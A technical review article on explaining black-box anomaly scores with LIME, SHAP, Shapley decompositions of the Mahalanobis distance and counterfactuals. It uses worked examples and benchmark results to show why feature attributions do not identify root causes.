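# Explaining black-box anomaly scores with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and why the explanations do not identify causes

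## What is an anomaly score, and what would count as explaining it?

Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find observations that do not fit the usual pattern of the data. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, factories to notice machines that have begun to fail, and network operators to spot intruders. A program called a detector takes in one data point at a time and returns a number, the anomaly score. A data point might be a card payment, recorded as an amount, an hour and a place, each of which is called a feature. A higher score means a more unusual point, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

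An anomaly score comes without a reason. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, describe a technician who looks after thousands of networked devices, a few of which are probably faulty at any given time. From the score alone, the technician learns which device to visit but not what to repair. Researchers have tried to provide the missing explanation with tools first built to explain predictions in general, chiefly LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. These are post-hoc methods, which work on a finished detector by feeding it inputs or inspecting its insides, without changing it.

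### From data to a score

A detector usually has to learn without labels, because real frauds and breakdowns are rare, few people have collected and labelled them, and the next one may not resemble any earlier one. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard approach, which is to assume that nearly all the data are normal, fit a model to the bulk of them, and treat departures from the model as suspect. Formally, anomalies are the points where the probability density of normal data is at or below some small cut-off. This works if normal points are concentrated in a limited region, while anomalies can lie anywhere outside it. It works less well if the training data contain unnoticed anomalies. For example, if a machine was already wearing out when engineers recorded its "normal" behaviour, the detector learns to treat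 the wear as normal.

Choosing the threshold is a separate decision. For instance, an operator can set it at the 99th percentile of scores for normal data and accept that one normal point in a hundred will raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real anomalies but produces more false alarms. That may be acceptable in a clinic that fears missing a disease, but probably not in a monitoring system that scores millions of events a day.

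As for the score itself, the oldest idea is distance from the mean. With one feature this is the z-score, the distance from the average in units of the standard deviation. With several features the usual choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$e(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, a table of the features' variances and of how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ corrects for both. An adult 190 cm tall is unremarkable, and so is an adult who weighs 55 kg, but someone who is both lies far from the centre of the data, because height and weight usually rise together.

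Other detectors estimate the whole probability density $p$ of the data and use the negative log-density, $e(x) = -\log p(x)$, as the score. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) uses detectors of this type, which rank points from lowest density to highest. Taking the logarithm changes the scale but not the ranking. If the fitted density is Gaussian, the negative log-density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so both scores rank the points identically. The rankings differ when the data form separate clusters, because a point in the empty space between two clusters can be at the mean, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero, and still have a very low density.

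Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, dropped the profile of normal data altogether. Their algorithm takes a random sample of the data, picks a feature at random, cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature, and goes on cutting the pieces until every point stands alone or the resulting tree reaches a height limit. An outlying point tends to end up alone after a few cuts, whereas a point in the thick of the data may need a dozen. The algorithm grows many such trees and computes

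$$e(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average path length, meaning the number of cuts on the way to $x$, and $c(n)$ is the path length one would expect for a typical point in a sample of size $n$. Short paths push the score towards 1. A typical path gives 0.5.

Another detector, the autoencoder, is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a middle layer too small to hold all of it. To copy normal data well, the network has to use regularities in the data, such as two sensors whose readings always move together. A row that breaks those regularities is copied inaccurately, so the score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, which is the squared difference between the row and its copy. Ruff and colleagues note that the network copies some anomalies accurately, so the detector misses them.

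Every detector has its own definition of an anomaly, even if its designers never wrote it down. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) compares that definition with the user's. For example, a bank wants to find people who obtain money or goods dishonestly, but its detector may flag only unusually large payments and payments from new places. An explanation tool might then report that a payment stood out because it happened at midnight, which matches neither the bank's idea of fraud nor the detector's rule.

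### How this differs from explaining a classifier

LIME and SHAP were developed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. A classifier that separates cats from dogs is trained on many pictures of both, and it labels a new picture by weighing the evidence for one class against the other. An anomaly detector's training data typically contain no anomalies, or a few unlabelled ones. Anomalies hardly form a class in the same sense, since anything outside the normal region counts as one. Without labels, it is hard to check the detector, let alone an explanation of it. The points that most need explaining also lie where data are sparse, so a tool that probes the detector near them finds scores that depend more on the type of model than on the training data.

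A high score also doesn't establish that anything is wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of an employee who copies and prints far more than usual on a company network. The employee is a statistical outlier but may have an innocent reason. An analyst has to investigate, and can easily overlook the few features that matter among thousands. Explanations are useful in practice largely because they help the analyst decide where to start.

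People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Sipple and Youssef take this from research in the social sciences and conclude that an explanation of an anomaly should include a normal point for comparison. Because a device in a building can have more than one normal mode, such as heating and cooling, they collect highly normal points from each mode and compare the anomaly with the nearest one. They also illustrate a case with two features in which the anomaly is equally far from two normal modes. Comparing it with one mode attributes the anomaly entirely to the first feature, and comparing it with the other attributes it entirely to the second. Neither attribution is a mistake, because "abnormal compared with heating" and "abnormal compared with cooling" are different things to explain.

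### Attributions, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals

An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a score. A positive number means the feature raised the score. In most methods the numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ add up to $e(x)-e(x')$, the difference between the scores of the point $x$ and some reference point $x'$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, because every method fixes, openly or not, what the point is compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

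LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, obtains its attribution by imitating the model in a small neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the point $x$ and generate many altered copies $z$. They run the black-box model $f$ on each copy and then look for a simple model $g$, usually linear and with only a few features, that makes

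$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$, so the fit matters most close to the point. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. All this requires is the model's output, and an anomaly score is as good an output as any other. The weak spot is the straight line. If $f$ bends sharply even in the immediate vicinity of $x$, no linear $g$ can follow it.

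The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the features are the team. A value function $v(S)$ gives the score one would expect on knowing only the features in the set $S$. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $d$ features the result is

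$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the averaging with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, replacing any unknown feature with 0. The model outputs 0 when only one feature is known and 1 when both are, so the feature added second is credited with the full 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so its average credit is ½.

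Shapley's formula is the only way of sharing that has four attractive properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry gives equal values to features that make the same difference to every set. The dummy property gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$. Additivity means that the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the SHAP family of methods on this formula and proved that a regression of LIME's kind returns Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which becomes impractical somewhere beyond twenty features, so the software often approximates. The formula also does not specify how to compute $v$, and most detectors cannot run with half their inputs missing.

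A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different result, rather than a list of contributions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. For an anomaly, the counterfactual is a version of the data point that the detector would score as normal, ideally one as close as possible to the original. There are usually several, and which is closest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues use "counterfactual" in a weaker sense than causal theory, where it means a claim about what would have happened in the world. Their counterfactuals describe only how the model would respond to other inputs, so one can state them without knowing what causes what.

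### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why a point raised an alarm may want to know which inputs moved the score. This is a question about the function $e$, and answering it requires only access to the detector and an agreed point of comparison. The answer can be correct even if the detector is bad at finding anomalies.

Or the person may want to know which features are abnormal, which is a question about the data. These can easily differ from the features that contribute to the score. If a detector ignores the hour of a payment, the hour contributes nothing to the score, however strange it is. It can also be hard to single out one feature as abnormal. For the tall person who weighs 55 kg, neither height nor weight is abnormal alone, but each is abnormal given the other.

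The question can also be what in the world produced the abnormality, which is what a technician usually needs to know. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes feature attribution, which explains a score with respect to a trained model, from root cause analysis, which looks for the variables that made the process itself deviate. An odd pressure reading in a plant can come from a broken sensor or from a real change in pressure. The reading is equally abnormal in both cases, but the first calls for a new sensor and the second for action on the plant. The most abnormal variable is not necessarily the root cause either, because disturbances spread from one variable to another. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a variable that only receives a shift from upstream can end up further from its usual values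 than a root cause does.

Stating this last question precisely requires a few terms, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the standard definitions. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, $X_j = f_j(\text{direct causes of } X_j,\ U_j)$, where $U_j$ is a noise term, independent of the other noise terms, that represents everything the graph omits. A root cause is a variable whose own equation or noise term was abnormal, rather than one that only passed on an abnormality. An intervention replaces one of the equations from outside, for example by fixing the variable at a chosen value. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. For example, open umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but closing them does not stop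 the rain (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*).

### A two-variable example

A very small system is enough to keep the three questions apart. Let $X$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y = X + N,$$

where the noise $N$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of $X$. The causal graph is a single arrow from $X$ to $Y$. Among observations that happen to have $Y=4$, the average of $X$ is 2, if both $X$ and $N$ are Gaussian. Force $Y$ to be 4 by an intervention and $X$ still averages 0, because nothing runs from $Y$ back to $X$.

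The detector is the squared Mahalanobis distance. $Y$ has variance 2 and its covariance with $X$ is 1, so

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad e(x,y)=2x^2-2xy+y^2.$$

For Gaussian data, the probability that a normal point scores above $t$ is $\exp(-t/2)$. Setting this to 1% gives a threshold of 9.21.

Suppose a new data point has $x=3$ and $y=4$. Its score is $18-24+16=10$, which sets off the alarm. About one normal point in 150 scores that high, so the alarm might be false. Taken separately, $x$ is 3 standard deviations from its mean, and $y$ is about 2.8 from its mean. The point came about because $X$ took the value 3 and the noise added 1.

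Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, use the same equation with $X$ set to 2 and noise of 1, so $Y$ is 3. This makes $Y$ slightly more extreme than $X$, at 2.1 standard deviations against 2. They still hold that $X$ contributed more to the outlier, because noise of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time and $Y$ was not unexpected given the high value of $X$.

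## How do classical statistical detectors explain their own scores, and what is lost with a black box?

The simplest classical detector computes a z-score for each feature, squares the z-scores and adds them up. It needs no explanation tool, because each squared z-score is already that feature's contribution to the score. For the point $(3,4)$ in the running example, $X$ contributes 9 and $Y$ contributes 8.

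The total of 17 is too high, though. $Y$ is usually high when $X$ is high, so the sum largely counts the same oddity twice. This detector also misses points that are unusual only in combination. At $(1.5,-1.5)$, $X$ is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and $Y$ is about 1.1 below, so the squares add up to only 3.4. But because $X$ and $Y$ normally move together, the squared Mahalanobis distance of this point is 11.25, which is over the threshold of 9.21.

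In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) tested detectors on strongly correlated synthetic data, with added anomalies that broke the correlations while each feature stayed near its usual range. ECOD, which scores a point by how far each feature lies in the tail of its own distribution, had an AUC of 0.53. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Diop's own detector, WAND, which uses combinations of features, reached 0.91.

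### An exact decomposition of the Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account, but it is less obvious how to divide it among the features. Written out, it is a sum over pairs,

$$e(x)=\sum_j\sum_k (x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)\,\omega_{jk},$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$. The terms with $j\neq k$ belong to two features at once. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, divided them using the Shapley value. Their value function $v(S)$ leaves the features in $S$ as observed, sets the others to their means and scores the result. They proved that the contribution of feature $k$ is then

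$$\phi_k=(x_k-\mu_k)\sum_j (x_j-\mu_j)\,\omega_{jk}.$$

A squared term depends on one feature, which receives all of it. A cross term is zero until both of its features are present, because a feature at its mean has a deviation of zero. The feature added second therefore gets the credit, and since each is second in half of all orders, they share the term equally. With 30 features, the general Shapley formula averages over about 537 million subsets for each feature, whereas this one adds up 30 products that the detector already computes to get the distance.

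For the point $(3,4)$, the squared terms are $2\cdot 3^2=18$ for $X$ and $4^2=16$ for $Y$. The cross terms add up to $-24$, so each feature gets $-12$. The contributions are

$$\phi_X=18-12=6,\qquad \phi_Y=16-12=4,$$

which add up to the score of 10.

The contributions do not show whether the two values fit together, so Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also report a pairwise interaction, $2(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)\,\omega_{jk}$. Here it is $-24$, and the negative sign means that each high value makes the other less unusual. For $(1.5,-1.5)$ the contributions are 6.75 and 4.5, in the same proportion as before, but the interaction is $+4.5$ because the values do not fit together. An analyst who saw only the contributions could not tell these two cases apart. The squared distance contains only products of two deviations, so there are no interactions among three or more features.

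The 18 is the score of the point $(3,0)$, which is itself an odd combination. The score of $X$ alone would be 9. A remark in the preprint equates the two, but they agree only if the features are uncorrelated. Using 9 instead would treat the absent feature differently and divide the 10 differently.

### From unusual rows to unusual cells

Some related statistical methods detect outlying cells (single entries in the data table) instead of outlying rows. This makes sense when there are many features. If 1% of all cells are corrupted at random and each row has 100 cells, about 63% of rows contain at least one bad cell. Discarding those rows would waste many good cells, and standard robust estimators fail once more than half of the rows are bad.

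These methods judge a cell by comparing it with the value expected from the rest of the row. In the running example, the expected value of $y$ given $x=3$ is 3, so the observed 4 is one standard deviation too high. The expected value of $x$ given $y=4$ is 2, so the observed 3 is about 1.4 standard deviations too high. Neither cell is unusual given the other, even though the row as a whole sets off the alarm.

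Mayrhofer and Filzmoser turned their decomposition into two procedures for finding bad cells. The Shapley Cell Detector moves the value of the feature with the largest contribution towards that feature's mean, recomputes the contributions, and repeats these steps until the row is no longer an outlier. The Multivariate Outlier Explainer works similarly, but instead of the mean it uses a value predicted from the cells it classifies as regular.

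Suppose every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. The row $(0,\,1,\,2,\,2.2,\,2.5)$ then scores 44.9, against a cutoff of 15.1. Its features contribute 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84 to the score, in that order. The Shapley Cell Detector flags the last three features, while the Multivariate Outlier Explainer flags the first two.

The first feature shows why. Its value is exactly its mean of 0, so the formula multiplies by zero and gives it no contribution, whatever the other values are. But given the other four values, we would expect it to be about 1.9, and 0 is more than five standard deviations below that. Both procedures are sensible, but one finds what makes this row differ from the average row, while the other finds which cells don't fit the rest of the row. We can't tell from the numbers whether three sensors read too high or two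 read too low.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also ran simulations in which they planted the bad cells, so they knew which cells were bad. The Multivariate Outlier Explainer had the highest precision, the share of flagged cells that were truly bad, in five of six settings. No method found the largest share of the bad cells in every setting, and the ranking depended on how strongly the features were correlated.

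### What the exact answer depends on

The decomposition is arithmetically exact, but $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are estimates. Anomalies in the training data can stretch the estimated covariance until they no longer look far from the mean. The usual remedy is the minimum covariance determinant estimator, which searches for the most compact subset containing at least half the data and estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from it.

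Estimation also becomes difficult when there are many features. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, so an ordinary covariance estimate can be inverted only with at least 785 pictures. Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser (2024), in *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data*, reduced the number of pictures needed by estimating one covariance matrix for the rows and another for the columns. Non-robust estimates of these matrices exist with as few as four pictures, although reliable ones need more. The squared distance still splits exactly into contributions from rows, columns or single pixels, but the method requires the covariance between any two pixels to be the product of a row part and a column part.

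A more basic assumption is that normal data form a single cloud with elliptical contours. If they form two clusters instead, the score for a point in the gap between them is wrong, even though the decomposition divides it accurately.

Even when the cloud is elliptical, the formula uses only means, variances and correlations. The covariance matrix shows that $X$ and $Y$ rise together but not which one drives the other, so the 6 and the 4 cannot identify causes.

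### Are black boxes more accurate?

Neural detectors can learn rings, clusters and curved relationships, but they are harder to explain than classical detectors. On tabular data, meaning rows of named features, the evidence that they are much more accurate is mixed.

Early comparisons did not favour neural networks. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) found that older kernel methods did slightly better on small tables with few features, though its experiments gave those methods an advantage in choosing their settings. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets and found that none of the 14 unsupervised ones was statistically better than the others. *ICLAD* (2026) likewise concludes from later studies that deep models do not consistently beat strong classical baselines on tables.

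The most striking case is DTE, a detector based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It came out in 2024 and beat 23 other methods on ADBench. Second place went to a method that simply measures the distance to a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training data. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, worked out why. A leading version of DTE ranks points in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours $n_1,\dots,n_k$. This distance can be written as

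$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\lVert x-n_i\rVert^2=\sum_j\Bigl[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (x_j-n_{ij})^2\Bigr],$$

where the bracket is the contribution of feature $j$. So in this case one can have the accuracy of the sophisticated detector and an exact decomposition as well. (The choice of neighbours does depend on all the features together, which the contributions leave out.)

However, ADBench may favor such simple methods, so the finding that they are as good as deep detectors partly reflects the benchmark. Ding and colleagues argue that its anomalies mostly resemble added Gaussian noise, which shifts many features at once and suits detectors based on overall distance. Nearly half of the datasets have fewer than 20 features, several are near-duplicates, and some are so easy that most algorithms score above 0.9. Their replacement contains 2,446 datasets, 790 of them with real faults, frauds and similar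 events.

Some newer evidence favours neural detectors. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets, training each on normal rows only. Its neural detector, Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM), had the best average rank, 5.7 by AUC. DTE's nearest-neighbour version was second, and kernel density estimation, a classical method that places a small bump of probability on every training point, was fourth. The difference in speed was larger. On a table of 299,285 rows and 500 features, TCCM scored the test data in 1.5 seconds, while DTE took over 13 hours. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts isolation forest and nearest neighbours as competitive baselines, but notes that most recent high performers are neural.

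Results on single datasets vary a lot. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that an autoencoder clearly outperformed isolation forest on bank marketing records. *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026) compares TCCM with isolation forest on four large tables, and TCCM outperformed it on three.

| Dataset | Neural detector | Its AUC | Isolation forest AUC |
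|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.617 |
| Faces (celeba) | TCCM | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Forest cover | TCCM | 0.923 | 0.816 |
| Telescope events (magic.gamma) | TCCM | 0.513 | 0.779 |
| Network traffic | TCCM | 0.998 | 0.959 |

The telescope result is fragile, since TCCM reached 0.81 on the same dataset with a different split into training and test rows.

Clean training data probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues and Szekeres-Kovács trained TCCM only on normal rows, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added more anomalies to the training data. Diop trained on unlabelled data with the anomalies left in, and isolation forest had a mean AUC of 0.854 across 16 datasets, compared with 0.790 to 0.821 for three neural detectors. Someone with a large archive of verified normal behaviour has more reason to try a neural network than someone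 with a raw log.

Labels may matter more than either choice. Han and colleagues found that with only 1% of anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods, which combine a few labels with unlabelled data, could beat the best unsupervised one. Szekeres-Kovács trained a decision tree on labelled rows and limited it to four levels of yes-or-no questions, few enough for a person to read. The tree had a higher AUC than TCCM on all four tables.

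The case for neural networks is much stronger for images, because a single pixel means little and the useful patterns involve thousands of them. The detector itself can still be simple. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which nearest-neighbour distance beat specially trained neural detectors after a pretrained network had converted the images into embeddings (lists of numbers). ADBench's image datasets also consist of such embeddings.

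With embeddings, the features no longer have a clear meaning. The distance between two embeddings still splits exactly, but into contributions from hundreds of unnamed coordinates. Diop tested WAND on bird photographs, with sparrows as normal and birds such as pelicans as anomalies. Using 312 named attributes for each bird, WAND separated the two groups perfectly, and an anomaly could be explained by the shape or length of its bill. WAND did almost as well with embeddings, at 0.99, but the explanation was a map of highlighted pixels, which a person still has to interpret. The named attributes came with the dataset, and most image collections have nothing like them.

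### Detectors built to explain themselves

Some recent detectors are designed to be more flexible than the Mahalanobis distance while still producing an attribution as part of the score. One of them, WAND, measures how far each point lies from the median along many directions, which are weighted combinations of features, such as $y-x$. It uses 1,024 random directions and one for each single feature. Only distance beyond what normal data would produce counts towards the score. In the running example, $y-x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the point $(1.5,-1.5)$ lies at $-3$, so it stands out along this direction although it doesn't on either feature alone.

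The directions that expose a point, which Diop calls witnesses, also explain its score. The credit a feature gets from each witness is proportional to its weight in the combination times its distance from its median. Here $x$ and $y$ have equal weights and equal deviations, so they would get equal credit. Diop derived a second attribution from the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature.

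WAND's mean AUC on 47 ADBench datasets was 0.777, against 0.762 for isolation forest, which is not a statistically significant difference. Diop tested WAND's explanations on synthetic anomalies with known altered features. Some of these anomalies simply had extreme values, and others broke correlations. The results are also AUCs, but here AUC means the probability that an altered feature ranks above an unaltered one. On 33 real datasets, where the right features are unknown, Diop instead measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked features with their medians to see how quickly the score falls, then putting them back to see how quickly it recovers. Random rankings score about 0 on this test.

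| Explanation | Extreme values | Broken correlations | Faithfulness | Detector runs per point | Milliseconds per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witnesses | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 extra | 0.04 |
| WAND, gradient | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0 extra | 0.05 |
| SHAP applied to WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 | 230 |
| LIME applied to WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 | 19 |
| ECOD's own | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 extra | under 0.01 |
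| Isolation forest's own | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 extra | 5.9 |

WAND's built-in explanations are several thousand times faster to compute than SHAP's. Their advantage in quality is smaller on broken correlations, where it would matter most. The best method scores 0.68 there and SHAP 0.63, so all the methods often point to the wrong features. The faithfulness test may also favour WAND somewhat, because it replaces features with their medians and WAND's witness attributions measure deviations from those same medians. As Diop acknowledges, the test measures only agreement with the detector's own score.

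Being able to inspect a detector's internals does not guarantee a good explanation. Isolation forest did worst, although its trees can be inspected. Diop credited each feature according to the cuts that isolated the point, weighting the cuts by depth, and the result was no better than chance.

TCCM trains a network to output $-z$ when given a normal row $z$, so adding the output to the input should give roughly zero. For an anomaly, the sum leaves a residual vector with one entry per feature. The length of this vector is the anomaly score, and Li and colleagues take the size of each entry as that feature's contribution. They trained TCCM on handwritten 1s and tested it on 7s. The large entries lay along the horizontal stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

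This reading can mislead because a strange value in one column can leave a large residual in another. Each feature's residual depends on the network's output, which depends on every other input. SHAP instead measures how the score changes when an input changes, so its attributions may not agree with the residuals.

Szekeres-Kovács compared TCCM's built-in ranking of features with SHAP's ranking for the same model, each averaged over the rows that TCCM had scored highest. The comparison used rank-biased overlap, which counts shared features and gives more weight to the top of the list. Computed for the ten highest-ranked features, it is about 0.65 for identical rankings. On the forest and telescope data, which have only ten features each, the overlap was 0.42 and 0.43, somewhat above the 0.30 that two random orderings would average. On the network traffic data, with 290 features, it was 0.24,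 far above the 0.01 expected by chance.

On the face dataset, where the anomalies were bald people, the agreement between TCCM's own feature ranking and SHAP's was 0.08, which is what random rankings of 39 features would give. TCCM ranked arched eyebrows, bangs and blurriness highest, while SHAP ranked chubbiness, grey hair and a double chin highest. The network had an AUC of only 0.64 on this dataset and may well have been relying on eyebrows, so SHAP's list is not necessarily the better account of it, even though it may look more sensible to a person.

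## How is LIME adapted to an anomaly score?

To explain an alarm, LIME fits its linear model to the detector's scores for altered copies of the data point, often several thousand of them. Ribeiro and colleagues weight each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. To keep the explanation short, they pick a few features with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. They then fit the linear model using only those features and read off its coefficients.

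When LIME is applied to a detector, its linear model predicts the anomaly score, a continuous number, instead of a class probability. This hardly changes the code, since LIME already fits a regression. Choosing the neighbourhood is harder, because a small one around an anomaly contains few or no normal points.

In the running example, suppose LIME draws copies of $(3,4)$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature. About 3% of them score below the threshold of 9.21, and only because this alarm was a narrow one. None comes close to 2, the average score of a normal point. A linear fit to these copies returns the gradient of the score:

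$$(4x-2y,\;2y-2x)=(4,\,2).$$

Near the point, raising $X$ slightly increases the score by about four times as much, and raising $Y$ increases it by about twice as much. These slopes describe the detector correctly there, but they are not shares of the score of 10, and they leave out how far $X$ and $Y$ are from their means. They also don't show how to make the point normal. Lowering $X$ by 2.5 would raise the score to 12.5, because an $X$ of 0.5 fits badly with a $Y$ of 4, whereas the linear model predicts that the score would fall to 0.

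### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

The obvious fix is to widen the neighbourhood to include normal data. Suppose LIME draws each feature of each copy independently from that feature's normal distribution, and the kernel gives more weight to copies near $(3,4)$. With many copies and no feature selection, the coefficients for this detector equal the gradient at the weighted average of the copies. That average moves from $(3,4)$ towards the mean as the kernel widens.

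| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Coefficient of $X$ | Coefficient of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 2.20 |
| 1.06 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 1.37 |

LIME's usual default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 1.06 here. At that width, $Y$'s coefficient is already larger than $X$'s. At a width of 2 the explanation leaves $X$ out, and at 3 it gives $X$ a negative coefficient. With a very wide kernel both coefficients approach zero, because the score rises on both sides of the mean and a straight line can't fit that shape. Measuring distance in standard deviations would keep the ratio of the coefficients at 2 to 1 for every width, but at the default width they would still shrink to 2.56 and 1.28.

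Such reversals also happen with real data. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) varied the kernel width for a model trained on wine measurements and saw a coefficient change sign. They recommend large widths, which avoid the most erratic range. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) advises against reading much into the size of the coefficients. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features.

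The copies also ignore correlations between features, because each feature is drawn independently. In the running example, such copies score 4 on average, twice the average for real normal data. A user who widens the neighbourhood to include normal points therefore also gets many artificial anomalies.

The standard LIME software for tables also cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles. For each feature, its linear model uses only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that two points in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The top bins in the running example start at about 0.67 for $X$ and 0.95 for $Y$, so the alarm at $(3,4)$ would get the same explanation as the point $(1,1)$, which scores 1. Their theorem does not cover points beyond the range of the training data, where many anomalies lie. It is probably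 better to switch the bins off when using LIME on anomaly scores.

### Multiplying the slope by the value

Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2019), in *ACE*, kept the neighbourhood small but read the coefficients differently. Their method, the Anomaly Contribution Explainer, draws copies from a normal distribution around the point with a variance of 0.01 in each feature. It fits a linear model to their scores by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and multiplies each coefficient $w_i$ by the feature's value $x_i$. A feature with a coefficient of only 0.01 then contributes 10 to the score if its value is 1,000. The final share of feature $i$ is

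$$c_i=\frac{\log(1+e^{x_iw_i})}{\sum_j\log(1+e^{x_jw_j})}.$$

The logarithm leaves large positive products almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep only features that raise the score. This discards information that an analyst might want, such as whether one reading makes another less suspicious.

For $(3,4)$ the products are 12 and 8, so $X$ gets 60% and $Y$ 40%, the same proportions as the exact contributions of 6 and 4. The proportions always match for a squared Mahalanobis distance, because the gradient times the deviation from the mean is twice the exact contribution. But the ridge penalty has to be weak. With the paper's formula and settings taken literally, the penalty dominates in such a small neighbourhood, and $Y$ ranks above $X$.

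Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated office computer logs, with an autoencoder as the detector. They planted anomalies by altering five of the twelve features, and in the cases they show, the shares their method assigned to the features were closer to the truth than LIME's. In a second test, they took the four malicious Android apps with the highest anomaly scores and flipped the ten yes-or-no features that each method ranked highest. Flipping the features their method chose lowered the score for all four apps, while flipping LIME's choices raised it by more than flipping ten random features did.

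This result probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues read LIME's output, as they themselves suspect, rather than from a flaw in LIME. They had coded the features as 1 and −1 and ranked them by LIME's coefficients alone. If a feature is −1 and has a positive coefficient, the linear model predicts that flipping it should raise the score.

### Comparing the anomaly with nearby normal points

Another approach deliberately includes normal points in the fit. In *Contextual Outlier Interpretation*, Liu, Shin and Hu (2017) take the normal points nearest to the anomaly and group them into clusters. They then sample artificial points around the anomaly to form a small class. For each cluster, they fit a sparse linear support vector machine that separates this class from the cluster. A feature counts as abnormal if its weight is large relative to the usual spacing of normal points along that feature.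 The final ranking averages over the clusters, with larger clusters counting more.

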